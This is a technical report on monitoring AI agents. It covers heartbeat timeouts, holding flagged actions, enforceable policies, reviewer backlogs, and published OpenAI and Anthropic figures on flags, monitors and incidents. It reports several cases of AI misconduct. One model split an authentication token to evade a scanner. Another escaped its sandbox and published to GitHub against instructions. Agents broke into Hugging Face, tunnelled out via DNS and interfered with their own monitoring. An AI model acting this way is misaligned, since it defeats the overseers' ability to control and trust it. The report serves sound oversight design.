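- **Accuracy:** the detector doesn't list working programs. In the strongest form it never makes this mistake, and in the *eventual* form it stops making it after some time.

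A detector must be both complete and accurate to be useful, since it could be complete just by listing every program from the start, or perfectly accurate by listing none.

Chandra and Toueg show how to achieve both completeness and eventual accuracy under partial synchrony. The supervisor lists the monitor as crashed if no heartbeat arrives within a timeout. If a heartbeat arrives later, the supervisor removes the monitor from the list and lengthens the timeout. Suppose the timeout starts at one minute and grows by a minute after each mistake. Once the gaps between heartbeats stay under ten minutes, the supervisor can make at most nine more mistakes. In the asynchronous model, the gaps could keep growing faster than the timeout, so the supervisor would keep making mistakes forever.

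The timeout in this scheme never gets shorter. If a bad week has raised it to three hours, a real crash months later goes unnoticed for three hours.

### Choosing a timeout

Eventual detection is enough to guarantee every flag an eventual response, but operators also have to care how long the agents run unwatched. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) notes that a detector that takes an hour to notice a crash can still be used to solve agreement problems in the asynchronous model, but is useless to an application that needs many agreements a minute.

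Suppose the example company's monitor, when healthy, falls silent for more than a minute 20 times a day, for more than ten minutes once a day, and for more than an hour twice a year.

| Timeout | False alarms about a healthy monitor | Runs that agents complete during the timeout after a real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 a day | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 1 a day | 278 |
| 1 hour | 2 a year | 1,667 |

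With a durable log, a replacement monitor can read all of those runs later, but by then an agent may already have copied the customer database.

The best timeout depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the supervisor responds by starting a second monitor, a false alarm only wastes some computing time and produces a few duplicate flags, so a one-minute timeout is reasonable. If the supervisor stops all the agents, 20 false alarms a day would be intolerable. Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs that Chandra and Toueg discuss, forces any suspected program out of the system, even a healthy one. Other programs then never see a false suspicion, but the timeouts have to be long because each mistake removes a working program. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui (2002), in *A Realistic Look at Failure Detectors*, argue that programs can reach agreement despite any number of crashes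 only if their failure detector makes no mistakes, which helps explain why most reliable systems imitate such a detector by removing suspected programs.

Chen and colleagues also separate how often a detector makes mistakes from how long each mistake lasts. Two detectors can both be right about a healthy program 75% of the time even though one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. The number of mistakes matters most if every false alarm wakes an engineer, but their total duration matters more if agents stand idle until the supervisor corrects itself.

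A supervisor can take longer than the timeout to notice that a monitor has crashed. In the usual design, the supervisor restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the monitor sends a heartbeat just before crashing and the network delays it by 40 minutes, the timer restarts about 40 minutes after the crash. The longest possible detection time is therefore the longest message delay plus the timeout, and the asynchronous model puts no limit on message delay.

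Chen and colleagues fix this by basing each deadline on when the monitor was due to send the heartbeat. Suppose it sends one every minute and the supervisor allows three minutes for each to arrive. If the monitor crashes just after sending the 16:20 heartbeat, the next one is due at 16:21 and its deadline is 16:24. The supervisor detects the crash within four minutes, however late the 16:20 heartbeat arrives. This version needs synchronised clocks, but they have another that doesn't. Slow heartbeats still cause false alarms in both.

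A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends heartbeats is working. Kafka therefore requires its servers to keep up with the log as well as send heartbeats, and stops counting a server's copy as up to date if it falls too far behind. The example company should likewise measure how far its monitor is behind the agents. A monitor that reads 39,000 runs a day while the agents complete 40,000 could send every heartbeat on time and still be 18 hours behind after 30 days.

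## Holding the agent until the flag is settled

Instead of relying on reviewers to answer in time, the company can make the agent wait for them. When the monitor flags an action, the harness refuses to run it, and the agent does nothing more until a reviewer has settled the flag. Let `open_i` be true from the moment the monitor raises flag i until the flag is settled, and let `act_i` be true whenever the agent behind flag i takes a step. The rule is then:

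For each flag i: `G(open_i → ¬act_i)`

The symbol `¬` means "not". The formula expresses a safety property, so an auditor can refute it with one log entry, such as a record of the agent running a command at 17:05 while flag 118 is open.

The hold also works without the five assumptions if the agent needs explicit clearance to continue. If flag 118 gets lost on its way to the queue, or the only reviewer resigns, no clearance arrives and the agent stays stopped. Restarting the agent still requires all five assumptions, and the company could obey the rule forever without anyone opening the queue.

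### What stopping an agent can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied what a program can guarantee if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system security mechanisms work this way. He shows that such a program can enforce only safety properties.

1. The enforcer watches a single run, so it has to judge that run without comparing it with others.
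2. It has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the enforcer must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the system might halt before taking that step.
3. It has to stop a forbidden run at some definite moment, so the run must break the rule within finitely many steps.

The promise that every flag will be settled doesn't fit, because an open flag is never proof that the promise has failed.

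One of Schneider's examples is a seller whose customer has paid. An enforcer can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the seller serve her, because the seller can stop. Similarly, the harness can keep the agent from doing anything but wait, yet the reviewer may still never open the flag.

Some safety properties can't be enforced either. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. No program can enforce this rule, because it would have to stop time. If the limit is measured in the system's own steps instead of seconds, a program can enforce it by stopping the system.

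So the company can't enforce a 48-hour limit on flag 118 by stopping the agent, because the limit passes on Wednesday at 16:20 whether or not the agent is running. But the harness can enforce a limit of 100 further actions while an agent has an open flag, by refusing the 101st. That limits how much the agent can do before anyone looks at the flag.

Schneider's result assumes that the enforcer can stop the system, that the system can't tamper with the enforcer, and that the enforcer receives every relevant step. The last assumption is hard to satisfy when an agent can write its own programs. A rule against sending messages works only if somebody has identified every way of sending one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose attempt to reach a private system failed because a scanner detected an authentication token. The model then split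 the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

### Withholding actions and releasing them later

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied enforcers that can also suppress a system's actions or insert new ones. Such an enforcer can act as if it had accepted an action, hold the action back, and release it once the whole sequence obeys the rule. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers proved that these enforcers can enforce some liveness properties.

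One such rule is that a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The enforcer holds every action until the audit happens, then releases them all, so outsiders see either no actions or a run that includes an audit. This doesn't guarantee an audit. If the audit never happens, no action is ever released, and an empty run satisfies the rule.

The example company could use the same method by letting an agent work on copies of its files and releasing the changes only after a reviewer has settled any flags. It would have to do this separately for each run. Ligatti and colleagues show why with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could follow this rule and still always have a resource open, because it opens another before closing the previous one. The enforcer then never reaches a point where it can safely release what it has held back.

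Flags can overlap in the same way. The monitor raises flag 119 before anyone settles 118, then 120 before anyone settles 119, and so on forever. Every flag eventually gets a decision, but at least one is always open. If the company released its agents' work only when no flags were open anywhere, it would release nothing.

Some actions also can't be faked. Ligatti and colleagues point out that an enforcer can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to have sent it. Similarly, the agent diagnosing the broken sales report can't continue without the contents of the customer database, and giving it a copy would expose the same customers. For actions like these, the harness has to either let the agent act or make it wait.

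### Where the waiting goes

Suppose the company has 1,000 slots for running agents, each with time for 40 runs a day. A flagged run stops and keeps its slot until the flag is settled. One reviewer settles 50 flags a day, oldest first. Without holds, her backlog would grow by 150 flags a day. With holds, there can be at most 1,000 open flags, because a stopped run can't raise more flags. No flag waits longer than 1,000/50, or 20 days.

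The number of working slots then settles at a level the reviewer can handle.

1. A working slot completes 40 runs a day, and the monitor flags one run in 200, so each working slot produces 0.2 flags a day.
2. The reviewer can settle 50 flags a day, which is what 250 working slots produce.
3. The other 750 slots contain stopped runs, which wait 15 days on average.
4. The agents complete 10,000 runs a day instead of 40,000.

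If customers still ask for 40,000 runs a day, the backlog of unstarted tasks grows by 30,000 a day. The company has limited how long a flag can wait by letting customers' waits grow without limit.

The 20-day limit still depends on the reviewer. If she leaves on a day when all the slots are working, half will contain stopped runs after three and a half days, and 90% after eleven and a half. Managers will notice the stopped runs much sooner than they would notice a growing queue of after-the-fact flags.

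### When nobody answers in time

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends passing the request to other reviewers or falling back on a safe default. Suppose the example company sets a 24-hour limit, and each run leaves its slot when the limit passes. The agents would then go back to raising 200 flags a day.

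| What happens after 24 hours | Result with one reviewer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The harness approves the action | About 150 flagged actions a day go ahead unreviewed | Anyone who can keep the reviewer busy can get an action through |
| The harness refuses the action | About 150 flagged actions a day never happen | Legitimate work fails, or the agent looks for another way |
| The flag goes to another team | About 150 flags a day land on another desk | That desk may be just as busy |

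Automatic approval satisfies the formula for bounded response if a decision by software counts as a response. But the monitor raised the flag so that somebody would review the action before it did any harm, and automatic approval, like a script that closes old flags, settles the flag without that review.

Automatic refusal makes the formula true just as easily. It is usually the better default because its mistakes lose work rather than let suspect actions through. But it can still cause harm. If the harness stops an agent halfway through a batch of payments, whoever restarts the batch may pay some suppliers twice. A refusal can also provoke the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect. The password case began when the agent asked for access to the database and didn't get it. When the harness refuses an action, it should therefore tighten the agent's other permissions or end the run.

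Escalation only postpones the choice to approve or refuse the action, because the last stage still has to make it. Two teams that escalate to each other can pass a flag back and forth forever, so the company needs a fixed number of stages and a last one that acts without waiting for anyone. For example, the reviewer might have four hours and her supervisor another four, after which the harness ends the run and withdraws the agent's access. The action then waits at most eight hours.

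Only a reviewer may settle a flag at the example company, so none of these timeouts can. A sensible compromise is for the harness to refuse the action when time runs out and leave the flag in the queue. But if the refused run also gives up its slot, the agents keep raising flags and the backlog again grows by 150 a day. The company is then protected from the action, but it still can't guarantee that anyone will review the flag.

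OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rule covers likely violations of a critical security boundary, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. But people have to carry out the pause, and in September an OpenAI training run continued for two and a half hours after its alert. A software timer would have removed the need for people to carry out the pause.

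### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs, on 9 November 2026. Diario TI and Raj describe how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job obtains an identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.
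2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before it produces anything.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher decides to stop the job, Control Room receives an order with the identifier and records the job as terminated.
5. Every engine then refuses the job's requests, whichever model it asks for.

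The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the engines use cached permissions to cope with the number of requests. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions in that time. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reports that if Control Room stops working, the engines refuse all requests until it runs again. Engineers call this design **fail-closed** because the agents stop when the oversight system is silent or broken. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this mode already applied to research on the most advanced models and would reach OpenAI's other research within days.

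A fail-closed design fits Schneider's theory well, since ruling out more behaviour can never violate a safety property. In the extreme case, an enforcer that stops everything satisfies every rule about what agents mustn't do, but no work gets done. A fault in a single central service can halt OpenAI's research in this way.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. Model output for research passes through far fewer pieces of software, so a faulty job can't skip the check. Someone could still start an engine without Control Room, by accident or on purpose, so OpenAI continuously sweeps for such engines. The system doesn't cover the models OpenAI serves to customers, which have separate procedures.

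The 35 seconds run from the order to stop, not from the flag. OpenAI's own statement, which NDTV quotes, starts the clock when Control Room "receives an instruction to stop a job". In the notation used here, OpenAI promises this:

For each order i: `G(order_i → F≤35s stopped_i)`

A flag won't necessarily lead to an order, and the 35 seconds begin only when an order is sent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring brings up concerning activity, and its teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both stages take the full time, an hour passes before anyone sends the order, and the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total delay. A monitor that sends the order itself can be much faster.

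The figure comes from OpenAI and has no independent confirmation. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

Control Room stops everything if it fails, but an individual job keeps its permission until an order withdraws it. That permission rule alone wouldn't stop the job if a monitor crashed or an alert went unanswered.

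The example company could instead give each agent a permission that expires after ten minutes. The monitor renews it only if the monitor is up to date with the agent's log and no flag on the run has been open for longer than the company allows. If the monitor crashes or reviewers leave a flag open too long, the permission expires without anyone having to send an order.

The harness doesn't need to determine whether a silent monitor is slow or dead, because the agent stops in both cases. It should count the ten minutes from when it requests a renewal, not from when the answer arrives, so that a slow answer shortens the permission. The harness's clock must run at roughly the right speed, but a clock that runs 1% slow adds only about six seconds to the ten minutes.

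The length of the permission involves the same trade-off as a timeout. A short permission stops agents whenever a healthy monitor sends nothing for a while, and a long one leaves them running unwatched after the monitor crashes. The harness must also deal with actions already under way, since a large database export that begins in the ninth minute will continue after the tenth unless the harness can interrupt it.

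### Stopping only part of the work

An agent can sometimes do useful work while one of its actions waits. Suppose the agent with the broken sales report also has to correct a date format and update the staff instructions, neither of which needs the customer database. The harness can hold the database request and every step that depends on its result, directly or indirectly, and let the agent do the rest overnight.

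This works best when the monitor blocks an action before it happens, because a blocked action produces nothing for other steps to use. In the original story, the monitor raised flag 118 twenty minutes after the agent had read the database. By then, anything the model wrote might have drawn on the data, so no part of the run was clearly unaffected.

How much to hold also depends on what the flag suggests about the agent. If the agent has only asked for something it isn't allowed to have, holding that request may be enough. If it has worked around a refusal, as in the password case, its other tasks are suspect too. OpenAI found with its long-running model that steps can each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would approve.

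On a larger scale, the company can pause some agents so that the reviewers can keep up with the others, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Some agents produce far more flags than others, so the best ones to pause aren't always the least important. Suppose 8,000 of the company's daily runs repair code and the monitor flags 2% of them, or 160, while the other 32,000 runs produce only 40 flags. If one reviewer is left, pausing the coding agents cuts her load from 4 to 0.8, and 80% of the company's runs continue. Pausing 8,000 of the other runs instead would save her only ten flags a day.

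The company has to start pausing agents before the reviewer falls too far behind, because agents in the middle of a run can still raise flags. With a single limit, the agents might stop and start all day, so it helps to use two. For example, the company could pause the coding agents when the oldest flag has waited 12 hours and restart them when the oldest has waited less than 4.

If the company never hires more reviewers, the coding agents may stay paused forever, which is starvation of agents instead of flags. The most urgent repairs could still go ahead if the company allowed 250 coding runs a day, which would add only about five flags and keep the load at 0.9.

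### The case against holding

Holding agents can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the model computation it covered. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, and it later reported great cost and delays to its research. Much of that delay came from making the jobs more secure, so simply waiting for reviewers would cause less delay.

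False alarms stop useful work too. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it added a monitor that could pause a session and ask the user to review it. If the alarm was false, the user could let the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Asking the user keeps the wait short, but the user wants the task finished and may approve too readily.

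Holding fewer actions is the best reply to both objections. AWS recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions by themselves, telling an operator about medium-risk ones, and requiring approval only for high-risk or irreversible ones. If 20 of the example company's 200 daily flags concern irreversible actions, one reviewer can settle those first and still have time for 30 others. The agents behind the other 180 flags keep working, but some of those flags may never get a response.

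A hold can also come too late. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which called for a submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It got around the restrictions on its isolated environment and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but pausing the model at that point could not have made the idea secret again, because other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission.

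The model took an hour to find a weakness in its environment, so a monitor that reads whole trajectories would have had time to pause it before it published anything. OpenAI later built such a monitor, replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. When an agent can do serious damage in a single step, a monitor doesn't have an hour to respond, so the harness has to check that step before running it. If the monitor finds nothing wrong with the step, it raises no flag and the agent isn't held.

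Holds also give people a reason to bypass them. An engineer whose urgent repair is held up by a flag will look for a way to release the repair, and if the company hasn't provided one, she may switch off the check for every agent. It is safer to let her release that one action under her own name. The flag should then stay on the queue so a reviewer still has to decide whether the agent should have been taking that action.

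## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own flags

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor the agents that work inside their own companies and have published figures on what happens to the flags. Readers can use these figures to compare the assumptions of delivery, retention, selection and effect with real pipelines.

Most of the figures are partial, and most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI claims to monitor most, but not all, of its deployment settings. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complain that developers disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and by their own metrics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found Anthropic's disclosures of August 2026 moderately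 reassuring, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week. Software filters the flags, AI models summarise what remains, and people read about 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues, who took these numbers from two Anthropic publications, calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

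Anthropic reports that when a flag reaches a person, the review almost always happens within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Its reviewers receive only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts, and they appear to keep up with those.

Suppose Anthropic promised that a person would settle every flag, but its staff kept settling 50 a week. Flags would arrive 2,000 times as fast as staff settled them. Even if staff took the oldest flag first, the last flag from the first week would wait about 38 years.

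Anthropic's current staff could probably read more than 50 transcripts, since that number depends on how many the filter lets through, and Anthropic could also hire more reviewers. The table shows how many reviewers it would need if each spent 30 hours a week on flags.

| Time per flag | Hours of review a week | Reviewers for a load of 1 | Reviewers for a load of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,333 | 278 | 347 |
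| 30 minutes | 50,000 | 1,667 | 2,083 |
| 2 hours | 200,000 | 6,667 | 8,333 |

Five minutes would be enough to review an obvious false alarm but not a long run. When METR (2026) investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Most flags at Anthropic surely concern simpler cases, but a reviewer with five minutes would still have to rely on an AI summary for many of them. A person would then sign off on every decision without exercising much judgment.

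### Whether software may close a flag

Anthropic could reply that it already acts on all 100,000 flags. On this view, a flag is a request for a closer look, and the filter provides it. When the filter closes a flag, that counts as a decision to do nothing, which takes effect at once. The definition of "settled" doesn't require a person. The example company added that requirement for its own flags, and Anthropic doesn't have to.

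This is a reasonable position if the monitor is tuned to raise many false alarms. Anthropic's search for signs of internet access gives it some support, because Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. Reading those transcripts at 50 a week would have taken people about 3,500 years. But finding known incidents is an easier test than finding new ones.

The main objection is that nobody has published how often the filter closes a flag that deserved attention. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. If they do, a second AI model can dismiss a flag because of the same error that led the agent to classify its action as harmless.

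If only a person's decision counts as a response, the filter has the same effect as strict priority on an overloaded desk. Flags it ranks too low wait forever, so the selection assumption fails for more than 99.9% of all flags.

People could check the filter by reading a random sample of the flags it closes. Suppose they read 50 a week for a year, 2,600 in all, and find no mistakes. If the filter's true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be about e^(−2,600p), which falls to 5% when p is 3/2,600, or about 0.12%. So they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 0.12%, assuming they made no mistakes themselves. But at 100,000 flags a week, the filter could still wrongly close about 115 a week, more than twice as many as people now read.

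A company can count flags closed by software as acted on if it says so when it makes the promise and if outsiders can see which flags these were. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report flags resolved by AI separately for each layer of monitoring, including their share of all flags and how long they took to resolve. Otherwise, a company could include these flags when it reports how many it settled, then leave them out when it describes how carefully people review flags.

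### OpenAI's random sample and its pagers

OpenAI also uses software to close most cases before anyone sees them. Pistillo and colleagues infer from figures OpenAI published in March 2026 that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories for human review.

Cases pass through classifiers, an AI reviewer and an investigating agent before they can reach a person. Diario TI (2026) adds details about the system as it stood in late October. The classifiers also pass on a random 5% of the traffic they don't mark. One kind of investigating agent looks for security cases that need intervention, and the other looks for misaligned behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

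OpenAI added the random 5% because it is still testing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the classifiers miss something an agent does once, there is a 5% chance that the AI reviewer sees it anyway. If the samples are independent, the reviewer has about a 50% chance of seeing it at least once when agents do it 14 times, and a 95% chance when they do it 59 times. The sample is therefore good at exposing repeated behaviour but will probably miss a single serious act. The AI reviewer must also recognise the problem.

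Diario TI reports that OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. But because of false alarms, OpenAI lets only alerts from its frontier training runs wake someone at any hour. It limits other alerts to working hours and has switched off notifications for the internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

Suppose an internal evaluation outside frontier training produces an alert at 18:00 on a Friday, and the office opens at 09:00 on Monday. Nobody hears about the alert for 63 hours, and the agent may keep working during that time. This delay doesn't violate any of the five assumptions, because it is finite. Codex flags don't trigger notifications, so OpenAI needs another reason to believe that somebody will eventually look at them, such as a daily check of the queue.

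OpenAI handles its customers' agents differently. A version of the system monitors external use of the models with the strongest cyber capabilities when those models have tools. It doesn't routinely send these cases to OpenAI's reviewers, but it can pause the conversation, and business customers can receive automatic alerts. Any human response to an alert has to come from the customer, so OpenAI can't guarantee one.

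### Runs and flags that never reached a reviewer

The best outside evidence on delivery comes from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. One researcher from each spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, testing OpenAI's internal monitoring with access to its code, settings and documentation. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports METR's estimates of how much agent traffic was eligible for monitoring:

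- 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface that programs use to request model output, for models at least as strong as GPT-5.5;
- 99.2% of internal Codex traffic.

METR said the estimate for the Responses API could be substantially too high or too low. The monitor could also miss eligible traffic. Between May and July, it probably missed about 10% of eligible Codex traffic because of a gap in its trigger conditions. If so, it read roughly 89% of all Codex traffic in that period. OpenAI's staff already knew about this gap and closed it during the test. When the test began, the monitor didn't cover any reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

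The same gap also created a liveness problem. The monitor reviewed a run only after the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely, even if the whole system worked as designed. METR recommends monitoring at regular intervals instead. It also recommends comparing a record of all model output with the monitor's logs, which would let an auditor find runs that the monitor never received.

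According to OpenAI's figures, the monitor fails on fewer than 0.2% of requests. At that rate, the example company would have up to 80 unread runs a day unless the software retried those requests.

These findings describe the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has greatly expanded it since. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Cross reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the two groups had not verified this. According to Diario TI, METR amended its notice on 29 October because one fix was still under way. The independent coverage estimates are therefore old, and OpenAI is the source of the newer claims about the current system.

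OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents interfered with the monitoring of their own work, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

Anthropic lost some flags in a way that hid the loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The traffic came from contractors' chats, not autonomous agents, but the same assumptions of delivery and retention apply.

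Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human message from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Rereading surviving logs can therefore make up for lost flags, but only if someone notices that the flags were lost.

Anthropic also took a long time to discover some of its agents' actions. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, its earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later discovered an incident from January, which makes the longest known delay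 about seven months.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors during the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but other systems raised alarms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
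| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage, and OpenAI took the compromised system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
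| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the evaluations and connect them with the break-in |

The alert of 27 June counts as settled because people read it and decided to let the run continue. For that alert at least, OpenAI met the kind of guarantee this report examines, but two weeks later its agents broke into another company. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

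Part of the problem was that information didn't reach the right people. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders came across it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or understand how important the agents' communication was. Even a flag that reaches the queue may lack the information that would change the decision.

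OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. According to Diario TI, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. Nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

Even if the replay is accurate, it tests only whether the monitors would have raised an alert, not what people would have done next. In June, the responders had an alert and didn't stop the run. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it expanded its monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence about whether the monitors would catch new kinds of attacks.

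The September case, in which an agent queried an outside chatbot, is better evidence because OpenAI's staff had to respond to it as it happened. The agent got through a gap in its isolation using DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The flag was delivered, retained and selected for review within minutes, and nearly all of the delay came after the review began. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation.

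The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* states that a run stops if staff can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes, but in OpenAI's own report the teams are only "expected to pause the relevant activity". OpenAI was developing an automatic stop for unanswered alerts in August and, according to Diario TI, was still working on it in late October, shortly before announcing Control Room.

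OpenAI deliberately doesn't change the reward for a training sample that sets off its monitors, or remove the sample from training. If a model loses reward whenever its visible reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. People can still use the flag to judge the training run as a whole, but the sample continues to influence the model before they reach a decision. An operator that promises to act on every flag raised in training should say whether this counts as acting on the flag.

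### Time-to-review-and-patch

Figures such as "within 15 minutes" or "within a week" each cover only part of the wait. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the whole of it as **time-to-review-and-patch**, the sum of three delays:

- from the agent's action to the monitor's flag;
- from the flag to the start of a person's review;
- from the review to an adequate remedy.

The table applies the measure to the September case and to the example company's password flag.

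| Case | Action to flag | Flag to review | Review to remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password flag | 20 minutes | 17 hours 40 minutes | 23 hours | 41 hours |
| OpenAI's September case | up to 15 minutes | 3 minutes | about 2 hours 30 minutes | up to about 2 hours 48 minutes |

The example company could save the most time by reviewing flags overnight and letting someone change passwords immediately. At OpenAI, even an instant review would have saved only three minutes. Readers couldn't see this difference from a single total, so companies should publish the three delays as well as their sum.

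Pistillo and colleagues describe the total delay as a window of temporary, unintentional handoff, because the agent can keep acting until people intervene. They also want governments to treat a sharp rise in the delay as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. For example, if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could handle only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks.

That example is probably too pessimistic about a single incident. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Many of the flags would also share a cause, so stopping one evaluation might deal with hundreds of them. The warning is more convincing for 5,000 unrelated flags, each needing its own decision.

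The measure differs in two ways from the time it takes to settle a flag. It starts with the agent's action, so a monitor that reads the log a month late makes the result worse, as it should. It ends with a remedy, which a false alarm doesn't need, so a company would have to measure dismissed flags up to the dismissal or report them separately. Either way, it still has to decide how to handle open flags, which have no total time yet.

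### Correcting for flags that are still open

Averaging the waits of closed flags, as most companies would naturally do, leaves out the flags that have waited longest and can make a neglected queue look excellent.

Suppose a company has raised 1,000 flags. It closed 700 of them after an average of 2 days, and the other 300 have each been open for 20 days. The company could truthfully report that it closes flags in 2 days on average. Counting the open flags at 20 days each raises the average to 7.4 days, but even that is too low because those flags are still open.

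A better estimate needs an assumption about the future. The simplest is that every open flag has the same chance, λ, of being closed each day, however old it is.

1. The 700 closed flags waited 700 × 2 = 1,400 days in total, and the 300 open flags have waited 300 × 20 = 6,000 days. Together that makes 7,400 days of waiting.
2. Under the assumption, a flag stays open for t days with probability e^(−λt), and the probability density of its closing at exactly t is λe^(−λt).
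3. Multiplying these terms for all 1,000 flags gives λ^700 × e^(−7,400λ). This is largest when λ = 700/7,400, or about 0.095 a day.
4. The average wait is 1/λ = 7,400/700, or about **10.6 days**.

The company divides the total time flags have waited so far by the number of flags it has closed. The result is more than five times the figure it announced.

Even the 10.6-day average may be too low. At a constant rate of 0.095 a day, only about 15% of flags would still be open after 20 days, but if the company raised all 1,000 at least 20 days ago, 30% have stayed open that long. There are probably two kinds of flag, easy ones that people close in a day or two and hard ones that people avoid. Nobody can rule out from a log that some of the hard ones will never be closed, in which case the true average is infinite.

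The company can avoid relying on a constant rate by publishing the share of flags still open after one day, one week, one month and so on, along with the age of the oldest open flag. For the 1,000 flags, it could report that 30% are still open after 20 days, which it can count from the log without assuming anything about the future.

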